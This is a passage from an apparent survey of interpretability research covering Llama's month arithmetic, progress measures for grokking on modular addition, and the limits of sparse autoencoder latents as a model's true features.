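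Distributed alignment search located the addition in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Just before this MLP, swapping the learned directions for the starting month changed the answer as predicted almost every time. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had already combined the month with the number. The circle of months was still present at the month's own token, but probes could not reliably find a circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The model therefore represents the months as a circle but doesn't seem to use that circle for adding.

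The best evidence comes from patching between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Conversely, patching from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14. Over 60% of these patches gave the predicted number, counting cases where the model gave that number plus 100. Month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March and a circle of 12 would represent both sums identically.

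The numbers do take the form of waves, but with periods suited to decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer, that write to these waves. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. Waves fitted to ordinary sums could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. This result calls for caution because the steering worked only when the researchers made the waves ten times their normal size, which may create states far from any the model produces by itself.

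So the use of waves and the Fourier methods for finding them carried over from the small networks, but the algorithm did not. A researcher who had seen the circle of months and assumed the same algorithm as in the small networks would have proposed the wrong explanation.

Llama also often computes the right sum but gives the wrong month. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total 63% of the time. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the model is always right when the sum is at most 12, but only 36.3% accurate over sums up to 96. Training it further on these questions sharpened the decimal waves. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model converts a sum into a month, so their explanation doesn't cover the step where many of the model's mistakes seem to arise.

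## Progress measures during training

The evidence for the trigonometric algorithm came from a fully trained network. If the explanation is right, researchers should also be able to apply it to earlier versions of the network and follow the algorithm as it forms. Nanda and colleagues did this to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it performs well on test data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this delay on small tasks such as modular arithmetic. When the delay ends, test accuracy jumps from chance to nearly 100%. The delay is longer when the network has less training data. Researchers cannot tell from test accuracy what changes inside the network during the delay.

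### Hidden progress on sparse parity

A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that changes smoothly before the network's behaviour changes abruptly. The idea comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied networks trained on sparse parity. Each input is a list of $n$ values, all 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them, which the network has to identify. With $n=50$ and $k=3$ there are 19,600 possible groups, and a guess that gets two of the three values right correlates with the answers no better than one that gets none right. Accuracy usually stays flat for a long time and then improves quickly.

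Two findings suggest that training does not search at random until it finds the right group. A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but none of a million training runs did. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network was trained on.

Barak and colleagues then analysed a simplified network that they could solve exactly. It splits the inputs into $k$ groups with one relevant input in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. For $k=3$, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, while the irrelevant weights stay the same on average. If every weight starts at 1, the relevant ones follow $w(t) = 1/(1-t)$. With 101 inputs per group, this gives roughly the following error rates.

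| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant weight | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 33 |
| Error rate | 50% | 49.8% | 47% | 34% | 7% | 0.1% |

The weight grows from the start, but the error barely changes for most of the run. Barak and colleagues therefore define a progress measure as a function of the weights that helps predict when training will succeed. For their ordinary networks, they used the largest change in any weight since the start of training.

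### Restricted and excluded loss

By Nanda and colleagues' definition, a progress measure must precede the jump and be causally linked to it. They built two such measures from the five key frequencies of their trained network, then computed them for earlier versions of it. Both measures begin with a Fourier transform of the logits over all 12,769 input pairs.

Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves at the key frequencies. It is low if those waves are enough to do the task. The transform uses held-out pairs as well as training pairs, but the paper does not specify which pairs enter the loss itself.

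For excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues do the reverse, removing only the key frequencies and measuring the loss on the training pairs. They expect memorisation to be spread over many frequencies, so the removal should barely raise the loss if the network has memorised those pairs, but should raise it a lot if the network uses the trigonometric algorithm.

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
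|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Low |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | – | Falls | Falls sharply |

By the end of circuit formation, the network can work out the right answers, but its memorised part still interferes on new pairs. Suppose the algorithm gives the right answer a score of 5, and the memorised part gives a wrong answer a score of 8. The network answers wrongly until the second score drops below 5. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, lowers that score because the memorised part is no longer needed to fit the training data. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy on new pairs improved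 well before the full network's accuracy did.

The same phases appeared in four more networks trained from different starting weights. All five networks had memorised the data by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. A network trained without weight decay never grokked, and its excluded loss did not rise. This is some evidence that excluded loss responds to the circuit and not just to longer training.

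Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual and not a sudden shift. This fits the formation of the circuit but fits cleanup less well, because the weights then shrink faster and concentrate sharply on a few frequencies. The network's internals therefore also change quickly around the time of the jump in test performance.

### What a smooth curve can show

The jump might come from the way researchers score the network. An answer counts as correct only if the right option has the highest logit, so accuracy can leap when the logits change slightly. Barez and colleagues describe a dispute over whether sudden new abilities in language models are artefacts of such scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that they are, but later studies found sharp changes in continuous measures too. In grokking, test loss also drops suddenly even though it has no such threshold, so scoring can't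 be the whole explanation.

Reliance on hindsight is a more serious problem. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, and the other four networks settled on different ones. When they instead computed excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value, the curves were broadly similar. This method does not require knowing the final frequencies, but it still requires knowing that the network uses waves. They also say that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all evidence for internal early warnings also relies on hindsight, because researchers found the signal after training and then looked for it in saved checkpoints.

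Preceding grokking is also weak evidence of causing it. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how many neurons share the same strongest wave or, in more complicated groups, the equivalent pattern. All 179 networks that grokked had memorised the training set first, and on average memorisation preceded grokking by a wider margin than this agreement among neurons did. Few people would conclude that memorising the data makes a network generalise. The timing of the agreement also barely predicted the timing of grokking (a rank correlation of 0.18). Sivasankar withdrew an earlier version's claim that the agreement was a causal precursor of grokking, partly because the experiment behind it had never manipulated the agreement.

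The timing also depends on the description the researcher uses. Sivasankar trained 20 networks to multiply modulo 97 and analysed the same activations with the answers in two orders. With the answers sorted by exponent, as in the discrete-log clock, the neurons reached the threshold for agreement before grokking in all 20 networks, by an average of 1,745 steps. With the answers in numerical order, they reached it in 19 networks, only three of them before grokking, and on average 789 steps after grokking. A researcher with the wrong explanation could therefore conclude that the structure appears only after grokking.

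Sager and colleagues found an internal change that would be an attractive progress measure because it precedes generalisation, but that is not necessary for it. Under ordinary training, their networks concentrate the computation in fewer neurons during the delay before generalisation. The effective share of neurons in use falls from 99.7% when the network first fits its training data to between 59% and 67% when test accuracy reaches 95%, and then hardly changes. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the network still grokked and used the same Fourier-based algorithm, but spread it across about 254 of its 256 neurons instead of 154. Test accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

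Measurements taken at the jump can also mislead. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions they use. In one comparison, networks trained with two different settings had ranks of about 46 and 48 at the jump, but about 42 and 12 after much more training. The first network had only partly generalised. The embeddings that did simplify took at least 10,000 further steps, so the point at which the "real" change appears to happen can differ considerably between measures.

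### Why the general solution wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, tried to explain why training moves from one solution to the other. They treat the network as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. With weight decay, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

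where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ is the loss on the training data, $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. If the generalising circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, the network will memorise first. Training can then lower the total loss by shifting weight to the generalising circuit.

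Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical data set size at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113.

They first measured efficiency in networks that contained only one of the circuits. They trained networks on random answers to get pure memorisation. For pure generalisation, they trained on large data sets and kept the networks in which the trigonometric waves made up over 95% of the size of the logits. As predicted, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits when the data set was larger, and the generalising networks did not.

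The next two predictions concern "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising when it continues training on a small enough subset of the same data. As predicted, test accuracy fell sharply from near-perfect to near zero as the subset got smaller. The theory also predicts that the critical subset size, below which ungrokking occurs, does not depend on the strength of weight decay, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. Nobody seems to have reported ungrokking before, so these results are much better evidence for the theory than a curve fitted afterwards.

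Finally, near the critical size a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and only moderate test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. This is the weakest of the four results, because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't strictly imply it, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

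These results support the claim that two circuits compete and that the more efficient one prevails. They do not specifically support the trigonometric algorithm, because any other efficient general rule would lead to the same predictions. The mechanistic explanation was still useful because it let the researchers check which circuit a network contained.

The theory's main weakness is its reliance on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, although dropout could replace weight decay. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, even as the overall size of the weights kept growing. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits by itself, which would make the theory consistent with this result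 but still needs testing. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a network trained on a bracket-matching task lost only 0.009 in accuracy when researchers switched off weight decay after grokking. The network therefore did not need weight decay to keep its solution, but the experiment started too late to show whether it needed weight decay to reach that solution.

Other changes to training shorten the delay. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), Lee and colleagues sped up grokking by a factor of more than 50 by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient, and Kumar and colleagues sped it up by removing the part that points along the existing weights. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) proposes another cause, named in its title, and lists the Fourier circuit among the indicators that earlier work had linked to grokking. Several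 of these accounts could be true together, since the reason a network ends up using an efficient circuit can differ from the reason that circuit takes a long time to form.

To show that a circuit causes the jump, researchers need to interfere with the circuit as it forms. Barez and colleagues describe two such experiments in language models. Olsson and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture so that the A B C A B circuit could form in a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner. Chen and colleagues (2024) suppressed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure, which delayed the grammatical ability that normally comes after them. A similar experiment on modular addition would block the key frequencies during training and test whether the network generalises later or switches to other frequencies.

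### Measures that need no known mechanism

Few networks have a known algorithm, so researchers have looked for measures that don't require one. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split a network into its last layer, which they call the readout, and the earlier layers, which produce the representation. In one measure, they project the representation onto random directions and find the smallest number of directions that keeps the classes separable by flat boundaries at least half the time. In another, they train a new linear readout on the same representation and compare its accuracy with the network's own.

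They applied these measures to modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations. In each, the representation improved gradually before the jump, while the readout remained biased towards the training data. This supports the idea of hidden progress without assuming anything about waves. However, the measures give the same account of tasks that networks solve with different algorithms, which limits what they can explain. They are still useful for diagnosis. Chou and colleagues found that a published case of grokking on handwritten digits came from an unusual training set-up that damaged the representation early on.

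A measure can give a useful warning without explaining the behaviour. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes "anti-grokking", in which a network trained without weight decay later loses its ability to generalise. A number computed from the weight matrices alone gave advance warning of the collapse.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that existing measures describe what networks with small weights look like, without proving that small weights require those properties. In their account, weight decay makes the embeddings evenly spaced. This is not enough for grokking, because the network can answer a new pair correctly only if the training set contains suitable pairs near it. They report that they could control the maximum test accuracy by choosing the training pairs. They also propose a simpler measure, the average distance between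 the embeddings $\phi$ of consecutive numbers:

$$\mathrm{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\lVert\phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\rVert$$

MED follows test loss closely, but much the same objection applies to it. If the embeddings lie on a single circle of radius $r$, MED equals $2r\sin(\pi k/p)$. For $p=113$ this is $0.76r$ at frequency 14 and $1.98r$ at frequency 52, although the network runs the same algorithm in both cases. Halving every embedding also halves MED, whether or not the spacing becomes more even. Excluded loss is better evidence about the computation because it tests whether the network's answers depend on particular waves. But Gu and colleagues are right that neither restricted nor excluded loss shows why training had to produce those waves.

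### Is the jump a real transition?

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, like water freezing. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this comparison in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, using a method from physics. In a true phase transition, fluctuations near the boundary keep growing as the system gets larger, while in a smooth crossover they level off. Bi and colleagues treated the modulus $p$ as the system's size and varied the fraction of pairs in the training set. For each trained network, they compared the representation's variance along its five highest-variance directions with its variance along all the others.

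They trained 50 networks at each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions, then ran a finer test with primes up to 397. Curves for different primes crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the first test and 0.42 in the second. The peak variation between networks kept growing with $p$, and a formula for continued growth fitted clearly better than a formula for growth that levels off (a difference of 16.8 on the Akaike information criterion). They compared only one simple formula of each type and could not determine whether the transition is continuous.

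This is further evidence that the sharpness does not come only from scoring accuracy, because their measure has no threshold. But they measured how the final network depends on the amount of data, not how one network changes over time. A sharp boundary of this kind is compatible with a circuit that forms gradually, and doesn't identify the circuit. The boundary's position probably also depends on how long the networks are trained. Bi and colleagues stopped at 40,000 steps, whereas some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised at least partly from only 12–16% of the pairs, in some cases after millions of epochs.

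## Whether autoencoder latents are the model's own features

In the modular addition networks, researchers found the variables with a Fourier transform. Nobody knows an equivalent transform for a language model, so researchers usually take the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as candidates. They offer four kinds of evidence that the model uses the variables these latents stand for, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest: how closely the SAE reconstructs the activations, how well the model performs when its activations are replaced with the reconstructions, how well a written label predicts when a latent is active, and how the output changes when researchers alter the latent.

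### Rebuilding the activations

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs of different sizes on the same activations, from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They measured the reconstruction error and the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

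A score of 100% means the model predicts text as well from the rebuilt activations as from its own. The table shows four of the eight SAEs.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | Loss recovered (mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
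| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

These percentages look high partly because the baseline is so bad. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that layer. If the normal loss were 3 and the ablated loss 10, a score of 98% would still mean a loss of 3.14.

A good score shows that the latents together keep most of the information later layers use. It is weak evidence about any single latent, because both measures depend only on the sum of the latents' contributions. One latent for "blue square" can add the same vector as a "blue" latent and a "square" latent together. Better reconstruction can also make individual latents less reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing more latents to be active at once lowered reconstruction error but made rare latents more likely to stop activating when the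 wording of a text changed.

### Written labels

Researchers usually have a language model write a latent's label from passages that activate it. They then test the label by having a model use it to identify which new passages activate the latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested each label on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not. The labels' average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter scored below 0.62.

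Balanced tests like this one overstate how well a label predicts a latent's activity in ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in 1,000, and its label correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. The label scores 0.9 on the balanced test, but in ordinary text fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the label would activate the latent, because inactive passages are far more common.

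A latent with a high label score tracks something recognisable in the text, but the model may not use it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 can also get high label scores.

Simpler scores can be even less informative. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that ranking latents by how often they fire produced a list of "most interpretable" latents that all had "the" as their top token. Another common score divides the probability of a word when the latent fires by the word's overall probability. Imagine two latents that each fire 10 times in a million tokens. The first fires on all 10 occurrences of a rare word, while the second fires on the only occurrence of another word and on nine unrelated tokens. Both score 100,000, so the score doesn't distinguish a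 latent that fires only on its word from one that usually fires on something else.

### From activity to effect

Researchers test whether a model's output depends on a latent by ablating it, or by amplifying it by adding a multiple of its direction (steering). They often choose which latents to alter based on which ones are active when a behaviour occurs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether latents chosen this way have the matching effect.

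Activity on natural prompts can fail to show what the output depends on, for example when two quantities always rise and fall together but only one affects the output. More generally, Guo and colleagues prove that if an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which it doesn't vary on natural prompts, natural activity need not determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect.

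The model's gradients provide the missing information, through the same kind of linear estimate as edge attribution patching. Guo and colleagues averaged this estimate over prompts and compared it with a regression that predicts the output from a latent's direction at the last token. They studied public SAEs for four models on eleven tasks, including capital cities, indirect objects and arithmetic. They selected latents using 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. One selection method, here called the activity score, ranks latents by a measure of importance that accounts for correlations between them.

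| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate as a share of the regression's prediction (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Right sign for ablations: gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right sign for ablations: regression | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Latent with the largest steering effect ranked first: gradient | 4 of 6 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
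| Latent with the largest steering effect ranked first: activity score | 1 of 6 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 4 |

The regression predicts the correct sign less than half the time, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It predicts no change whenever a latent is active only before the last token. In the first three models, it missed the effects of roughly one-third of the selected latents, mostly for this reason. Averaging over token positions in a later analysis fixed most of these cases, but the regression still overstated the effects.

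In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent with the highest activity score barely changes this probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. Yet ablating the top-ranked latent changes the activation four times as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

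The gradient estimate matched small steering steps almost exactly and remained useful up to the largest activation that each latent reached, but it failed for most latents at five times that size. Even an accurate prediction doesn't identify the latent's role because, as with the dormant directions in GPT-2, steering might work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### Testing thousands of latents at once

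Dictionaries are so large that testing every latent for an association with an outcome can produce many false positives. If a researcher tests 16,384 irrelevant latents at the usual 5% threshold, about 819 will pass by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) argues that label scores, ablations and correlations don't control the share of false discoveries, and proposes a method called knockoffs. The method creates a fake copy of each latent's activity, with the same correlations but no additional information about the outcome. Each original latent has to predict the outcome better than its copy does, and the number of copies that predict it better than their originals gives an estimate of how many originals passed by luck.

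A simpler remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of latents. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) divides by the full dictionary size, although most latents never fired on its synthetic videos of moving balls. This makes false positives rarer, but a latent that didn't fire might still encode something the videos didn't contain, such as increasing brightness.

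*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* adds two safeguards. It chooses each latent's concept on one part of the data and tests it on another, and it compares each latent with three controls matched on average activation. Such controls are informative only if the matching preserves the right property. One artificial control in the paper kept almost none of the original latents' association with their words (a ratio of 1.0–1.2, compared with 137–187 for the originals), so beating it proved very little.

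These methods reduce false associations, but Guo and colleagues point out that controlling selection errors doesn't test the effect of an intervention. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) separates association from causal effect by giving latents one of three labels. A latent associated with a concept is a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if it survives new data and matched controls, and "causal" only if it also passes intervention tests. Other 2026 papers develop tests that remain valid however long a researcher keeps collecting data, including Khera's for validating latents and Asiaee's for causal claims more generally.

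### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A latent can pass several of these tests and still have a misleading name. The least troublesome case is splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". The broad and narrow descriptions may both be useful, but a researcher who ablates only one of the narrow latents would underestimate how much the model relies on first letters.

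Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model has a feature for "starts with L" and another for "lion", with perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length one. Its activation on "lion" is $u+v$. The SAE can rebuild this in two ways:

- A "starts with L" latent and a "lion" latent each have an activity of 1. The sparsity penalty is proportional to $1+1=2$.
- A single "lion" latent has the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt 2$ and an activity of $\sqrt 2$. The penalty is proportional to 1.41.

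A sparse autoencoder can encode "lion" with two latents, one for "starts with L" and one for "lion", or with a single "lion" latent that also includes the "starts with L" direction. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but training penalises active latents, so it favours the second. The "starts with L" latent then activates on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion". A list of its strongest examples would contain only correct cases, so it would not reveal that the latent misses "lion".

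Chanin and colleagues found an autoencoder latent for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the first-letter direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter. This effect disappeared when they removed the first-letter part of the latent's direction before ablating it, so the model was using first-letter information carried by the "short" latent rather than the "starts with S" latent.

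They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed information.

Making the dictionary smaller causes a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. In one of their toy models, feature $f_1$ occurs alone 30% of the time and together with a second feature, $f_2$, 10% of the time. $f_2$ never occurs alone. The SAE has only one latent, which should ideally represent $f_1$. If its direction is at an angle $\theta$ to $f_1$, the expected reconstruction error is

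$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

The error is 0.10 at $\theta=0$, where the latent is exactly $f_1$. The minimum error is 0.07, at about 17 degrees, where the latent is $0.96f_1+0.29f_2$. The SAE therefore has a lower error when the latent mixes in some of the second feature than when it represents the first one correctly.

To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs and trained them further. If the old latents had contained parts of the newly represented features, training should have moved them along the new latents' directions. The old latents moved more along these directions than along random ones at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, though the effect was much smaller in the wide SAEs. Absorption gets worse as width increases, while hedging decreases, so there may be no width that avoids both.

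### The unexplained remainder

The latents don't capture some of the activation. Going from 768 to 98,304 latents reduced the reconstruction error of the GPT-2 dictionaries by only 58%. Part of the remaining error is information that the dictionary has missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for "make sure" that has no counterpart in the SAE with 768. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Leask and colleagues saw a similar pattern across 657 latents that had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

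Adding more latents may not remove all of the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues, cited in *A is for Absorption*, found that some of it does not break down into linear directions. Researchers often add the error back when they intervene on latents, as Guo and colleagues did, so that the rest of the model runs normally. This is sensible for measuring one latent's effect, but an explanation that lists only latents then omits the error, which the model was still receiving.

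### Different seeds and different sizes

If latents were the model's own features, training a second SAE on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched latents across the two SAEs to maximize similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

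With nine SAEs in total, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others. Shared latents had better labels on average, but some unshared latents also had good labels, so a good label doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear in another SAE. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had a label score of 0.87, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

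Gerasimov and colleagues report more favourable results. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and found that 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They required only the decoder directions to match, and their dictionaries were smaller, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty on activity had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less well.

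Masking the unstable latents harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than masking stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Labels for unstable latents also described fragments of words more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of labels for stable latents.

These latents don't recur individually, but the space they span largely does. Suppose one SAE has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No latent in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents described another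 SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as that SAE's own main directions did.

They reproduced this in an artificial dictionary with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that shared subspaces can produce unstable latents, but not that they explain every unstable latent in a language model. The recurring space in GPT-2 is also broad, with an effective dimension about 60% of the whole activation space, so knowing the subspace doesn't narrow down the individual features much.

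Dictionary size also makes it unclear whether latents are the model's own features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. Inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one often reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Latents in larger dictionaries tend to combine features, so they can be broken into smaller parts. For example, if each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents and activate two per input, while a larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one.

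They tried to break such combinations apart by training another SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with "E". A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its decompositions aren't complete either.

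### Whether matching latents do the same thing

Two latents can point the same way but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what they do. Li ablated a latent in one SAE, separately ablated its match in another, and measured how far apart the two effects were:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

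where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the changes in the model's output, summed over the same images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. An effect in the same direction but half as large would just pass.

The study covered two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings with 2,560 pairs each. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches between trained latents. Many latents therefore have a counterpart that works the same way, but the proportion depends heavily on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE.

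Li also used the latents' contributions at the layer itself to derive a check that takes less computation. If $c$ is the similarity of two latents' directions, $\rho$ the similarity of their activity across inputs and $r$ the ratio of their strengths, the error at that layer is $1+r^2-2rc\rho$. Two equally strong latents with identical directions but an activity similarity of 0.5 have an error of 1, far above the limit. This check predicted the wrong result for at most 1.3% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for a rule based only on encoder and decoder directions.

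A latent that reappears when the autoencoder is retrained with new seeds can still fail to match a feature of the model. Retraining tests whether a latent depends on chance, but it cannot detect a bias that all the runs share. Absorption may well be such a bias, because it lowers the training loss.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Different decompositions of the same activations can both be accurate.

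There is evidence that latents are better than arbitrary divisions. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents on each prompt and tested whether the effects of single latents added up to the joint effect. They repeated the test with random rotations of the latents' contributions, which covered the same space and had the same total. The latents' effects added up more simply in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, simple addition left 2% of the variation unexplained for latents and 12% for the rotated directions. However, random rotations are a fairly weak baseline, and latents from an autoencoder trained with another seed might do just as well.

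This defence works for claims about content. A researcher can use a latent to show that activations contain information about first letters, or to suggest a hypothesis, even if another SAE would divide the information differently. It also works for claims about a specific intervention, such as "ablating this latent raises the probability of 'Turkish' on this prompt", if someone has measured the effect. It can also work for claims about a recurring subspace, though these are less specific.

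The claim that a particular latent is the model's own variable, or that an explanation built from latents has the same steps as the model's computation, still needs evidence that the latent has the predicted effect and has no hidden exceptions such as "lion". A dictionary also can't support a claim that something is absent from the model. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. If the list has no latent for deception, the relevant information might still be in the unexplained remainder, absorbed into narrower latents, or represented by a latent that appears only when the dictionary is trained with another seed.

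## Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE breaks an activation vector into latents, but an explanation of a behaviour must also show how one set of latents produces the next. This is hard with SAEs because an MLP layer usually lies between the two sets. Each latent affects many neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one latent on a later one depends on what else is active. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, which let researchers calculate how much each latent adds to each later one.

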